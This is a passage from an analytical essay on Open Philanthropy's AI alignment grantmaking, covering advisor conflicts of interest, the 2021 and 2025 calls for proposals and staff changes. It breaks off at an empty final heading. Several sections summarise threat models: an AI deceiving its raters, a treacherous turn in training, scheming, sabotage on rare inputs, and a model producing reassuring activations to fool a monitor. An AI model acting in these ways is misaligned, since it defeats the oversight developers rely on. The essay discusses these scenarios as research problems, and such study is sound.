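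The rules have since become more specific. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* gave examples of lasting conflicts, including an employee whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. Karnofsky was in that position during the later part of the OpenAI grant. The current version, from Coefficient Giving, also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards and suggests observing board meetings or giving detailed feedback instead. The 2025 summary did not mention board seats. Under the current rule, Karnofsky's seat at OpenAI would have needed a special justification.

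The public summary applies to "team members" and has no separate rule for outside technical advisors. Staff who investigate or recommend grants must keep lists of their relationships, but the summary doesn't require an outsider who advises an officer on a proposal to disclose that the applicant is a friend or former supervisor. Coefficient Giving may cover this in contracts or in its full internal policy, but the gap matters here because outsiders supplied so much of the technical judgment.

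### Steinhardt's supervisor and Olah's contact in Montreal

Steinhardt was a doctoral student of Percy Liang's at Stanford, where he studied how to make machine learning reliable. In May 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,337,600 over four years for Liang and three graduate students. An earlier $25,000 grant had paid for Liang's time during the planning. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* lists his main topics: making systems resist deliberate attempts to fool them, checking that software does what its designers specified, getting systems to estimate their own uncertainty, and giving them goals in ordinary language.

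Two technical advisors reviewed Liang's proposal and recommended that Dewey support it. This is clearer evidence of influence than anything about the OpenAI grant. The advisors were largely positive, though they disagreed with Liang and with each other about the value of some parts. Open Philanthropy also planned to rely partly on their evaluation of the work when deciding whether to renew the grant.

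Open Philanthropy did not name the two advisors or the three students. Steinhardt may have reviewed his own supervisor's proposal, or Open Philanthropy may have deliberately asked others. The grant page now has no relationship disclosure, and riceissa's list leaves out this grant, so it can't show whether the page used to have one. Open Philanthropy later gave Stanford another $1.5 million for Liang's alignment research, but did not say what the advisors had thought of the first four years.

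The grantee also influenced the funder. Liang had once persuaded Dewey, who was sceptical at first, that a line of research was likely to be useful. Open Philanthropy gave this as a reason not to insist on its own view where it still disagreed with Liang. Liang was not a neutral source, because he was applying for money, but a program officer who refused to learn from applicants would have missed much of the best expertise available.

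Open Philanthropy directly funded Steinhardt after he became a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, giving $100,000 towards running his laboratory, which works on aligning machine learning systems. Under a separate contract, it paid Steinhardt and three colleagues $2,351 for the technology costs of a project on attacks that a system's designers had not foreseen. Dewey investigated the contract. Open Philanthropy's pages on the two payments don't mention Steinhardt's advisory work. Steinhardt and Olah also wrote parts of the 2021 public call for proposals.

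Olah was at Google Brain in 2016 and is best known for trying to work out what happens inside neural networks. According to riceissa, he and Dewey both had disclosed ties connected with a $2.4 million grant in July 2017 to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA), a leading academic laboratory. The current grant page has no disclosure. Open Philanthropy (2017) reported that its technical advisors spoke highly of Yoshua Bengio, who led MILA, but that some had reservations about his research plan. The praise helped the grant, and Open Philanthropy was not especially worried about the reservations because it expected researchers in a new field to disagree.

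Olah had also co-founded *Distill*, an online journal that published clear explanations of machine learning. Open Philanthropy gave it $25,000 in March 2017, and riceissa recorded no disclosure for the grant.

### Christiano's work at Ought and the Alignment Research Center

Christiano's ideas also influenced work outside OpenAI. Ought, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy first funded in 2018, studied whether people could answer hard questions by dividing them into small ones that others could answer separately. The approach was closely related to his plan for training AI on reasoning that people approve of, and he publicly encouraged others to support the work. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Open Philanthropy also funded. ARC worked on theoretical problems closer to his own interests.

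A founder's interest in a grant to his own organisation doesn't show that he advised the funder about it, and someone who was an advisor in 2017 may no longer have been one when a later grant was made. Both Ought and ARC received their money after Open Philanthropy had stopped publishing relationships by default, so if a grant page mentions no conflict involving Christiano or a member of staff, that doesn't mean there wasn't one.

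For each advisor, the table separates connections from what is known about the advice.

| Advisor | Connected grants | Connection | What is known about the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | OpenAI, $30 million | Employer; close ties to Karnofsky | Technical advisors helped to identify OpenAI as a leading lab, but Open Philanthropy did not say which ones |
| Christiano | OpenAI, $30 million; later Ought and ARC | Employer; related research; founder of ARC | The same for OpenAI; being connected with Ought and ARC does not show that he advised on their grants |
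| Olah | MILA, $2.4 million; *Distill*, $25,000 | Disclosed relationship; co-founder of *Distill* | Unnamed advisors praised Bengio |
| Steinhardt | Liang, about $1.3 million and then $1.5 million; his own laboratory, $100,000 | Doctoral supervisor; direct recipient | Two unnamed advisors recommended the first Liang grant |

### The reviewers' ties to MIRI

Some of the people who judged MIRI in 2016 also had ties that could have made them too generous. Christiano had collaborated with its researchers, including with Yudkowsky on a 2013 paper about logic and probability. Open Philanthropy had avoided older papers partly for this reason. Dewey had worked with MIRI too. Luke Muehlhauser had been MIRI's executive director before Soares and had since joined Open Philanthropy's staff.

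The MIRI grant page once disclosed several of these relationships. According to riceissa, it listed Christiano and Steinhardt among the advisors, and Beckstead and Dewey among the three staff members whose opinions determined the grant. It also listed Muehlhauser and Toner, but not Amodei, Olah or Karnofsky. The current page has none of this information, and riceissa's summary does not describe each person's relationship with MIRI.

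Lewis, the reader who had bet that a second review would not be better, thought these ties made the verdict more convincing. He argued that if Christiano and Dewey knew MIRI well and Open Philanthropy still found the research unimpressive, it was unlikely that Open Philanthropy had simply failed to understand it. Soares replied that he wasn't surprised that Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt had been unconvinced, because MIRI had not talked with them much about the reasons for its agenda. He was surprised by how much he and Dewey disagreed, given Dewey's background.

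Even one advisor's ties could bias him in different directions. Christiano had collaborated with MIRI and had also developed a competing approach. Loyalty to former colleagues may have contributed to his relative optimism about MIRI, which does not look like an attempt to hold back a rival.

### What a stricter rule would have changed

A reviewer can be biased without being dishonest. Researchers usually choose the approach they think is best, and may then struggle to imagine a very different one working. They also notice the strengths of papers they know well. In a review of *Asymptotic Convergence*, one advisor named work by Christiano and Steinhardt as better. That may have been fair, but an advisor with another background would probably have named other papers. Friendship adds a different pressure, since it is awkward to tell someone you live with that his favourite project is not worth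 funding.

Conflict-of-interest rules deal mostly with friendship, family and money. They are less useful against the most relevant tie in the 2016 review, which was that all four advisors had just published a competing agenda. Coefficient Giving's list of what staff must disclose doesn't specifically mention rival theories. Such a rule would be hard to write because anyone who has thought seriously about alignment will prefer some approaches to others.

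Open Philanthropy could have tried a stricter policy on personal ties. The Hewlett Foundation (2020), a large American grantmaker, bars directors, advisors and staff from taking part in decisions in which they have a conflict of interest. If Open Philanthropy had applied that rule to everyone with a disclosed relationship to MIRI, it would have lost Christiano, Steinhardt, Beckstead and Dewey, as well as both assessments of logical induction. The only advisors left would have been Amodei and Olah, who, according to Soares, had heard little about the reasons for MIRI's agenda.

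Hewlett's rule may not count every professional acquaintance as a conflict, so this example is extreme, but it shows why a funder in a small field might hesitate to exclude people. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder that also supports AI safety research, faced the same difficulty and proposed a compromise. Under its draft policy, *Request for Feedback*, relatively few conflicts would prevent a grant or exclude a fund member completely, but a current or recent romantic relationship would exclude the member. To compensate, the fund would aim to make all relevant conflicts public when it recommended a grant.

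Open Philanthropy was equally reluctant to exclude people, but after August 2017 it was no longer as open. Its concern about privacy was reasonable, particularly for romantic relationships, but applies much less to professional ties, which made up most of riceissa's list. Open Philanthropy could have reported that a reviewer was the applicant's student, or had recused themselves for that reason, without revealing anything about their private lives.

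The commissioned academics were also unimpressed by *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence*, so the advisors' low opinion of those papers probably reflected more than a preference for their own kind of research. But the advisors' answers about relevance, which a commitment to a competing agenda was most likely to affect, had no such outside check.

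## The 2021 call for deep learning projects

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy told researchers what it wanted before they applied, whereas in 2016 it had decided what to ask about MIRI's papers after they were written. Nick Beckstead, who had led the 2016 investigation of MIRI and would soon leave Open Philanthropy, ran the call with Asya Bergal. *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $1 million per project over at most two years. Anyone could apply, with or without the backing of a university or company, but the project had to fit one of four research directions.

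Beckstead and Bergal wanted "projects working with deep learning systems" that could help people understand alignment or make progress on it. They focused on scenarios in which people build advanced AI from large neural networks. In 2016, the possibility that deep learning would soon lead to transformative AI had counted against MIRI's research, but by 2021 every applicant had to work from a similar assumption.

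### Two staff members' view of the risk

Beckstead and Bergal thought it plausible that AI systems would do the vast majority of productive work more cheaply than people later this century. They worried that systems more capable than people would acquire goals nobody wanted, and would seek and keep power until people had little or no influence over the future. If safer systems were slower or more expensive to build, people might have economic and military reasons to use less safe ones.

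One obvious remedy is to train a neural network on people's ratings of what it does. Beckstead and Bergal listed four ways this could fail. If a network is learning to manage a company's finances, its raters may be unable to tell whether a complicated transaction is a good idea. The network may also learn to make bad transactions look good to them. Even if every rating is right, the network may skilfully pursue the wrong goal in a new situation, which they called "competent misgeneralization". Or it may be preparing a treacherous turn, behaving well during training only so that the company will deploy it.

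Beckstead and Bergal noted that this account "may not be representative of the views of Open Philanthropy as a whole". Applicants still had to explain how their project would help to avoid these failures, or otherwise make it less likely that power-seeking AI would take control from people, and the two promised to examine the explanation critically. Their view therefore became part of the test, though the word "otherwise" left some room for applicants who understood the danger differently.

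### Who wrote the four directions

A different person wrote the detailed text for each direction. The bylines in Bergal's *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (2021) include Jacob Steinhardt for measuring and forecasting risks, Ajeya Cotra for techniques for enhancing human feedback, and Owain Evans for truthful and honest AI. Chris Olah wrote the text on interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a neural network, though its byline lists only Bergal and Beckstead. In a comment under Olah's *Interpretability*, Bergal explained that she and Beckstead had given him some feedback and had posted it for him because they didn't want to commit him to answering comments. Steinhardt and Olah had been two of the four technical advisors who reviewed MIRI's work in 2016.

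Steinhardt wanted researchers to measure dangers that might get worse as AI systems improved, because nobody had yet found an adequate way to measure many of the most important risks. One of his examples was a coding assistant that writes correct code for an expert but buggy code for someone whose own code looks like a beginner's. If the assistant could have written correct code for both, the difference shows that it is not really trying to help the beginner. He counted any reproducible quantity connected with a phenomenon as a measurement, but explicitly excluded thought experiments and theorems.

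Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, was interested in how people could judge work they do not fully understand. For instance, raters who speak only English might have to train a system to translate from a language they don't know. In *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, Cotra suggested training a second AI system to point out flaws in the first system's statements, or splitting a hard judgment into smaller questions that the raters could answer. Both suggestions were close to Christiano's work, and she linked to two papers he had written with Amodei and others. She wanted applicants to develop and test such strategies, preferably on OpenAI's GPT-3 or a similar large language model.

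Olah asked for research that could turn the millions of numerical parameters in a trained network into an algorithm people can read. Someone reading it might then notice a danger nobody had thought to test for, as programmers can when they read ordinary code. He preferred a rigorous understanding of a small part of a network to a vaguer understanding of the whole, but he also wanted the method to have a plausible path to understanding everything. That goal was far off. The largest piece anyone had decoded, the curve-detecting part of an image-recognition network, had about 50,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a language model.

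Olah expected most successful proposals to resemble Circuits, a series of articles in his journal *Distill*, though he was open to other ideas that met his requirements. Using his own line of research as the model for others may well have been sensible, since few people knew the subject as well as he did.

The fourth direction rested on a distinction between truthfulness and honesty. A system that believes the Earth is flat is honest but not truthful if it says so, and truthful but not honest if it says the Earth is round only to do better in a science quiz. Evans, who had input from five people including Bergal, wanted researchers to define these ideas more precisely, measure them, or find ways to make systems more truthful and honest without making them worse at other tasks. He also described a kind of experiment that Christiano had proposed, in which researchers would train a system to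 translate German, Spanish and French, teach it to answer honestly about the German and Spanish, and then check whether it was honest about the French too. Christiano wrote none of the four texts, but his ideas shaped at least two.

Steinhardt is the clearest case of an author Open Philanthropy also funded, through the grant for his laboratory. The evidence that it funded Olah is weaker, despite his connection with *Distill*. According to Longterm Wiki's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, Open Philanthropy's $25,000 went towards a prize for clear explanations, and Olah was one of the other donors. None of the four authors appears among the published recipients of the 2021 call.

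### Whether a theorist could apply

Beckstead and Bergal did not ban theory. They asked applicants to outline "any experiments you want to run", which suggests that a project could have none. But a mathematician's request for two years of funding to extend logical induction would probably have been a poor fit. Steinhardt wanted measurements, which a new theorem would not have provided. Cotra wanted strategies that people could test, and Olah wanted algorithms recovered from real networks.

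The mathematician would have had the best chance with Evans, who invited work on definitions. He asked, for example, what it means for a language model to know something. GPT-3 might correctly predict that a scientist would answer "yes" to a question and that a layperson would answer "no", but it is unclear whether GPT-3 itself knows that the answer is "yes". Evans also wanted a better account of calibration, which usually means that a model's probabilities match how often it is right. Researchers mostly applied this to the words a model might produce next, but he was more interested in the probability the model assigns to a claim, such as that it will rain next week, however the model phrases it.

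A theory of uncertain reasoning could conceivably help with that. But Evans wanted definitions that were "fruitful for ML [machine learning] research", and noted that the relevant parts of one of his earlier papers were more philosophical and less closely connected to such research. The mathematician would have had to change the question from how an ideal reasoner should assign probabilities to what a particular kind of neural network believes. The call therefore covered conceptual work about neural networks but not purely theoretical work on ideal agents.

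In a footnote to the final version, Beckstead and Bergal acknowledged that other approaches might work. One was to argue from a system's internal structure or training that its goals will remain acceptable even when people can no longer give it useful feedback. They also thought there might be approaches that don't use human feedback. They did not tell people with such ideas where else to apply. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, by contrast, included theoretical approaches among its 21 areas.

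There were other routes to funding outside the call. Open Philanthropy supported Christiano's organisation ARC in March 2022 and again later that year, the second time with $1.25 million over two years. Even then, it emphasised that ARC was looking for techniques usable in existing machine learning systems. Bergal also chaired the Long-Term Future Fund, which gave John Wentworth, an independent researcher, $35,000 to test his "natural abstraction hypothesis", roughly the idea that very different minds will tend to arrive at the same concepts. This project was closer to agent foundations than anything in the call, though the claim it tested was empirical. The fund itself partly depended on Open Philanthropy, which provided about 45% of its funding in 2022, according to the Long-Term Future Fund (2023).

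### What changed between the draft and the final call

In August 2021 Open Philanthropy shared an incomplete draft on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, and asked for comments. It said it was "unlikely to add or remove research directions at this stage" but was willing to change anything else. The final call kept the same four directions.

| | August 2021 draft | Final call |
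|---|---|---|
| Maximum grant | $750,000 | $1 million |
| Project description | Less than 10 pages | 2 to 5 pages |
| Deadline | 1 December 2021 | 10 January 2022, later extended by a week |
| Truthful and honest AI | Unfinished, with a note to add more reasons for it | Finished, with reasons connected to human feedback |
| Approaches without human feedback | Possibly viable, but "not the focus" | Possibly viable |

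Open Philanthropy had also included a draft application form with an optional question asking for references. It especially valued references from people who had worked on alignment, which would have helped applicants who already knew someone in the field. Beckstead and Bergal did not mention references when they listed the final form's contents, though the form may still have included the question.

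The most relevant objection came from a commenter who thought that a lot of useful, underfunded safety research applied equally well to systems not based on deep learning, and asked whether there would be another call for such work. One of the organisers replied that the call was an experiment and they didn't know whether there would be others. The organiser said they would be happy to fund projects within the four directions that applied to both kinds of system, but would judge them by how well they dealt with the problems of deep learning.

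This reply is the clearest statement of how the organisers would have treated a general theory. Their rule gave a theory no extra credit for applying to agents of every kind, although people who study agents this broadly usually consider that a strength, because the results should still hold if people start building AI differently. The commenter, who admitted to being biased, suggested adding theoretical models of AI safety or analyses of how systems might fail. The final call had no separate direction for either, although Steinhardt was willing to consider work that identified new failures if they could plausibly occur in large deep learning systems and would probably get worse as the systems improved.

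Christiano's public response, *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), was much more favourable. He agreed with nearly all of Olah's text, though he stressed that he was not an expert on the subject. If anything, he wanted researchers to study even smaller parts of a network and worry less about whether their methods would work on large ones. He thought researchers could probably automate the steps a person takes to understand a network, and do so efficiently enough for the largest models.

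He also proposed a demanding test of understanding. In one experiment, Olah and his colleagues had switched off the neurons that seemed to detect curves, and the network's accuracy fell by 3.3%. Substituting a curve detector they had written by hand recovered about half the loss. Christiano thought this was the right kind of experiment but wanted the replacement to work at least as well as the original.

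Christiano and Olah disagreed mainly about neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as wheels, women and trees. Olah saw these as an obstacle that researchers should try to remove. Christiano suspected that most neurons in a powerful system would be like this, and that asking what one neuron means might make no more sense than asking what one transistor in a computer means. They disagreed about theory, but both already accepted that neural networks were the thing to study.

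### The assessments and the awards

Open Philanthropy planned to assess proposals in two stages, and might interview applicants who passed the first or send them more questions. It didn't announce who would assess the proposals. Steinhardt published five criteria for his own direction: whether a project would help people anticipate future problems, whether its measurements were sound, whether it was on topic, whether its data were varied enough, and how good its methods were. He also said a well-designed study that looked for deception and found none would still be valuable. Applicants to Open Philanthropy usually got less detail than this, but neither the scores nor the reasons for individual awards are public.

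Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) dated the awards to April 2022 and put the total at $14,459,002. The organization had recommended almost exactly that amount in general support for MIRI from 2016 to 2020. The table counts the recipients Open Philanthropy named in 2022 and those on the most recent list.

| Direction | Author | Named in 2022 | Named by May 2025 |
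|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring and forecasting risks | Steinhardt | 2 | 2 |
| Techniques for enhancing human feedback | Cotra | 7 | 7 |
| Interpretability | Olah | 6 | 6 |
| Truthful and honest AI | Evans | 7 | 8 |
| Other | None | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | 24 | 24 |

The published totals differ because Open Philanthropy revised the same figure twice, so adding them together would count the same money more than once. In March 2024 Open Philanthropy raised the figure by about $1.24 million to $15,700,072 and added Surya Ganguli, Daniel Kang and David Krueger to the list. By May 2025 the total had risen by about another $905,000 to $16,604,737, according to Good Ventures' page of the same name (2022), and the list also included Yonatan Belinkov. The new grants probably explain much of the increase, but there are no individual amounts to confirm this or show how much each direction received.

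The number of names stayed at 24 because Open Philanthropy removed four others: Monte MacDiarmid, Kevin Wang, Gabriel Recchia and James Payor. They were the only people on the original list without an institution beside their names. Open Philanthropy gave no reason for removing them, and their absence does not show that they returned the money. Both lists begin with "Recipients include", so there may have been other recipients.

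Nearly all the remaining recipients are university researchers. Some are known for theoretical work, such as David McAllester, who studies the mathematics of machine learning, and Ganguli, who develops theories of how neural networks learn. But the theory of learning systems is quite different from agent foundations, and the lists don't describe the projects they proposed.

Payor is the most likely exception. He has worked on how programs can cooperate by proving things about one another, a subject close to MIRI's research. In 2022 Open Philanthropy listed him and Chelsea Finn of Stanford under none of the four directions, so it was evidently willing to fund some work that didn't fit them neatly. It is unknown whether his project was theoretical.

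## Staff changes after 2020 and the 2025 call for proposals

Dewey and Beckstead, two of the three staff members whose opinions had determined MIRI's 2016 grant, had left by the time Open Philanthropy made the awards from its 2021 call. The third, Karnofsky, moved on from technical grants later. Their successors published a much longer list of the research they wanted, including several kinds of theory. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved a grant for alignment theory and experiments that was about 11 times as large as all the general support Open Philanthropy had recommended for MIRI from 2016 to 2020.

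### From Dewey to the present team

Cotra described the staff changes in October 2023 in *New roles on my team*, an Open Philanthropy post meant to attract job applicants. Dewey led the programme at first, and Catherine Olsson had joined him by around 2019. By 2020 or 2021, Beckstead was managing both of them, along with half of Bergal's time. Dewey, Olsson and Beckstead all left for other roles in 2021.

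For a while, nobody had overall responsibility. Karnofsky handled the larger grants, such as those to the research nonprofit Redwood Research, and Bergal handled the smaller ones, including the 2021 call. Then Karnofsky left grantmaking to work on AI risk directly, and Bergal moved full time to another team. Cotra started in October or November 2022 (she gave both months), around the time the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Grantees of its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, needed other funders, and Cotra was soon working full time on rescue grants. She began running a more normal programme in late January 2023.

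| Period | People responsible | Staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Until about 2019 | Dewey | Olsson joined by around 2019 |
| About 2020 to 2021 | Beckstead, managing Dewey and Olsson | Also half of Bergal's time |
| Late 2021 to autumn 2022 | Karnofsky for larger grants, Bergal for smaller ones | No overall lead |
| Autumn 2022 to at least October 2023 | Cotra | Max Nadeau joined in 2023 |
| 2026 | Nadeau and Jake Mendel as program officers | Matt MacDermott also recommends grants |

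There seems to be no equally detailed account of what happened after October 2023. Nadeau and Mendel's current roles appear in *Coefficient Giving*, a page by the AI safety research programme MATS for people who want to train as grantmakers through it. Nadeau previously researched interpretability and the robustness of machine learning systems, and Mendel was a research scientist at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The page doesn't list Cotra or Peter Favaloro, who was on the team around the time of the 2025 call, but it includes only staff who offer to mentor MATS fellows, so their absence doesn't show that either had left.

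Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million for technical AI safety in 2022, and that she had recommended a similar amount in 2023 by October. This was considerably more than in each of the several years before, even though fewer people were working on it. She thought more staff could easily double the total and would also make the grants better. That suggests Open Philanthropy was missing good projects, but she did not name any that it had delayed or declined for lack of time.

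She also didn't mention any written criteria that Dewey or Beckstead had left for her. She told job applicants they would be building a new version of the programme "from the ground up". The change of staff doesn't show that the standards changed, because Open Philanthropy had publicly stated what it wanted in its 2021 call, and Cotra had written one of the call's four research directions herself. She advertised one job for a specialist in a single subfield, giving alignment theory as an example. In 2025 the team still warned grant applicants that it might be unable to judge some theoretical proposals.

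Open Philanthropy first gave Dewey a grant in May 2021, and in 2022 it recommended another $175,000 for his work on alignment. According to Open Philanthropy, he would continue working on a website explaining how AI poses a global risk and on proposals for safety experiments. The grant page identifies him as a former program officer but doesn't name the person who assessed his application. It may have been Bergal, who had worked with him and was handling smaller grants for much of that year.

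### How the 2025 call worked

Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million on the 2025 call over five months, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Researchers first sent a 300-word expression of interest and could expect an answer within two weeks. If interested, Open Philanthropy asked for a full proposal. For a small grant, the proposal and a short video call would probably be enough for a decision.

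The team starred the eight of its 21 research areas that it was especially eager to fund, and put a dagger beside three for which it would have "a high bar". It advised anyone choosing between areas to avoid those three. Seven of the 21 areas were about examining or using what happens inside neural networks, a subject both Nadeau and Mendel had worked on. The detailed guide cites some of Mendel's research. This fits the team's admission that the list leaned towards what its evaluators knew, though many other researchers were working on the subject too.

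Projects had to study large language models or offer insights that could plausibly transfer to them. This was a little more welcoming to theorists than the 2021 call, but a pure mathematician could still have trouble applying. One of the organisers listed common weaknesses in proposals in a reply to Open Philanthropy's (2025) announcement on the EA Forum. Some applicants did not read the eligibility criteria, show that they understood earlier work, or explain what was new about theirs. Others had no experience of machine learning projects, and the organiser advised them to find a collaborator or mentor who had some.

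Staff time also affected the standard. The call closed in April, but the team was willing to consider full proposals into August and September. It warned that it would raise its bar as staff moved to other projects. It might have rejected a proposal in September that it would have accepted in June, even if nobody had changed their mind about the research.

### Why the team wanted theory

The team saw a need for theory because many of the other methods it was keen to fund work only while an AI system cannot outsmart the people overseeing it. For systems far more capable than people, the team thought safety would probably require "fundamental research toward a more principled theory" of how AI behaves. People trust nuclear power plants and orbital rockets because engineers have tested theories of how they work, and the team wanted something similar for AI.

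This is close to the argument for HRAD that Dewey and Karnofsky wrote down in 2017. The main difference is that MIRI wanted a theory of how an ideal agent should reason, while the 2025 team mostly wanted one that predicts what the neural networks companies train will do.

In Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), the team conceded that fundamental research often takes years or decades to produce anything useful. A footnote gave three ways there might still be enough time. AI might take many years to become dangerously superhuman, or society might deliberately slow its development. If neither happened, researchers could use increasingly capable AI assistants to automate the theoretical work.

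The detailed guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), has four mainly theoretical or conceptual areas. One of them covers two quite different kinds of work, which the table lists separately.

| Area | Mark | Required | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating rare misbehaviour from a network's internals | Star | No specific conditions | Cases where ordinary sampling can check the answer |
| Inductive biases | None | Realistic assumptions, checks against real networks, possible use on systems like language models | Early experiments, first on small models |
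| Conceptual clarity: essays on AI risk | Dagger | Deep engagement with existing arguments, a record of clear writing | First-hand experience of the research discussed |
| Conceptual clarity: the nature of agency | Dagger | Deep engagement with earlier work, a strong record in philosophically difficult subjects | Connections with experiments |
| Moonshots for aligning superintelligence | Dagger | A strong record in a field with little feedback, relevant expertise, a specific danger to tackle, a technical core, a strong case that the problems are tractable | A chance of matching current methods in computing efficiency |

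### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Suppose a language model would sabotage a user's work on one input in a billion. A developer who tests it on a million typical inputs has about a 0.1% chance of seeing this even once. If customers then send it ten billion requests, it will probably happen about ten times.

The starred area is about estimating such probabilities before anyone has seen the failure. It builds on work by Wu and Hilton, part of the theoretical programme at Christiano's organisation, ARC. They asked how to estimate the probability that a model's output has some property, given a precise description of the inputs, when the property is too rare to find by random sampling.

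In one method, importance sampling, the tester tries more of the inputs that seem likely to cause failures, then corrects for this by giving each of those failures less weight. If the tester makes a suspicious kind of input 1,000 times more common than usual, each failure it causes counts as a thousandth of a failure. This can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed, but the tester still has to find some inputs that make the model fail.

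Activation extrapolation avoids that requirement. A network converts each input into lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces an answer. In a simplified example, the model commits sabotage whenever one of these numbers exceeds 6. On ordinary inputs, that number follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It will probably never exceed 5 in a million tests, but the developer can calculate from the curve that it will exceed 6 about once in a billion inputs. However, the curve may not hold for values far beyond any the developer has observed.

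Open Philanthropy therefore wanted researchers to try their methods on failures just common enough to count by brute force, so they could compare the estimate with the true rate. It was most interested in extrapolation, which might still work when a failure is too rare, or its causes too complicated, to find with importance sampling. It also welcomed work on better importance sampling, partly to find out how far that method could go.

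This is a form of logical uncertainty. The network and the distribution of inputs already determine how often the model will fail, but the full calculation is too large to carry out. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisors were unsure why MIRI cared so much about logical uncertainty. Nine years later, an applied version of it had a star in the guide. Researchers can test this version's estimates on an existing network and find the bad ones, which they could not do with the work in MIRI's papers. The guide does not mention logical induction here, so the star is not evidence that the team had come to think better of MIRI's theory.

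Christiano's influence is easier to see, because the guide recommends his writing on why rare failures matter and builds on his organisation's research. But the call does not name the technical advisors who helped with its list of areas, and the guide has no acknowledgements, so it is unclear whether he or anyone else at ARC was consulted.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of Open Philanthropy's guide (2025) pointed out that estimating how often a model will misbehave doesn't by itself make the model behave better. Developers would have to train the model to lower the estimate, and the estimate would have to stay accurate during that training. Otherwise the model might just learn to produce reassuring activations. The guide did not make staying accurate during training a central requirement, and the commenter did not expect researchers to achieve it.

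### Which behaviour training is likely to produce

Many different networks can fit the same training data equally well. The inductive biases of a training method are its tendencies to find some of these networks rather than others. This matters most for scheming, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue another goal later. A sincere assistant and a schemer could give the same answers throughout training, so the data alone can't determine which one the developer gets.

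A theory of inductive biases might help predict whether training would produce a schemer. A schemer has to do some extra reasoning about whether anyone is watching, so training that favours quick computations could make scheming less likely. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had discussed this kind of preference, called a speed prior, and the guide asked researchers to find out whether anything similar operates in realistic training. It also asked for separate answers for three stages: when a model first learns from large amounts of text, when developers train it further to be helpful, and while it is working on a long task.

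Several of the other suggested projects start from existing mathematics and try to bring it closer to real networks:

- Neural tangent kernel theory describes training in an idealised limit of extremely wide networks, and singular learning theory studies the geometry of the parameter settings that fit the data. Researchers could work out how ordinary deep learning departs from the limits these theories assume.
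- They could treat a network as a circuit of simple logical operations and ask which circuits training finds easily. A theory of this might start with small models that learn complicated structures one step at a time.
- Classical learning theory gives guarantees that hold for any data, but these are far weaker than the performance people see in practice. Better predictions might be possible for new situations that differ from the training data only in certain known ways.

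The guide also says that proposals to explain why neural networks learn so well should address the "no free lunch" theorem. By this theorem, no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible patterns, so the explanation has to include something special about real-world data.

To be eligible, researchers had to avoid relying heavily on assumptions that fail in realistic cases, and to check that real networks don't commonly violate their claims. A theorem about a reasoner with unlimited computing power would probably not have qualified. The team thought thorough experiments were usually a better way to answer questions about current language models than mathematics. It made an exception for questions that experiments alone can't settle, such as whether any possible input would trigger some behaviour, and expected these questions to become more important as AI improved.

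Mathematicians could also apply under an unmarked area about small "toy" networks. Gross and colleagues had written rigorous proofs about how such networks behave. Someone who doesn't understand a network may have to check every input separately to prove something about it, but someone who knows how it works can often cover many inputs with one argument. Open Philanthropy's guide included a request for tests of whether understanding a network leads to shorter proofs about it. If so, a short proof would be more objective evidence that a researcher had understood something than an advisor's impression.

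### Agency, essays and moonshots

Most of the conceptual clarity area was for essays by people who knew the debates about AI risk well. They could explain or criticise a research programme, investigate how a catastrophe might happen, or ask when it would be safe to hand alignment research over to AI. The guide's examples of good earlier writing included Kosoy's account of her own theoretical programme and Soares's criticisms of other people's. Both had written papers included in the 2016 review. The team was therefore willing to use theorists associated with MIRI as models for this kind of work.

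The same area included the topic in the call closest to agent foundations. The team said it "may also be interested" in basic research on agency and intelligence, such as how to recognise an agent, whether an AI represents its goals separately from its beliefs, or which superintelligent minds would be stable when they reflected on themselves. MIRI had worked on a version of the last question in the HOL paper. The team wrote that progress on agency had been extremely difficult and had little connection with real AI systems. It accepted that this was partly because the work concerned systems nobody had built yet, but it preferred proposals with some link to experiments.

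Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for the dagger. The subject had attracted more intellectual interest than its tractability justified, and the team "may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". The second reason is candid, but a higher bar is an odd response to a lack of expertise. Evaluators who can't tell good proposals from bad ones will reject both more often, and may favour applicants with impressive records over applicants with good ideas. Open Philanthropy had commissioned outside academics in 2016, but the 2025 call didn't mention doing so.

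The marks are better explained by whether the team could see a way to make progress and check that progress than by whether an area was theoretical. The team gave the same two reasons for the dagger on a more experimental area, designing language models that are easier to understand, and it gave a star to rare misbehaviour, one of the most mathematical areas.

The moonshots area, on paper the most open-minded part of the call, was for entirely new plans to align superintelligence, because the existing ones might fail or rest on confused assumptions. Applicants had to make a strong case that the central problems were tractable, show some chance of feedback from the real world, and explain how success would prevent scheming or make it manageable. A theorist with a promising but half-formed idea would have found these requirements hard to meet. As a partial solution, the team offered a planning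 grant of three or six months to develop the idea, discuss it with advisors and look for partners.

Commenters on the Alignment Forum disagreed about the moonshots. The commenter who had doubts about rare misbehaviour was sad that so little of the call was about building AI that does what its developers intend, rather than testing systems or doing basic science. This commenter didn't expect much to come from the moonshots either. Another commenter wanted more moonshots and fewer improvements to familiar methods, since AI companies would develop those improvements anyway if they were useful. The first replied that it was strange to prefer moonshots while worrying that nearer-term research would not be ready in time. Neither asked for more work on ideal agents.

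### What the call led to

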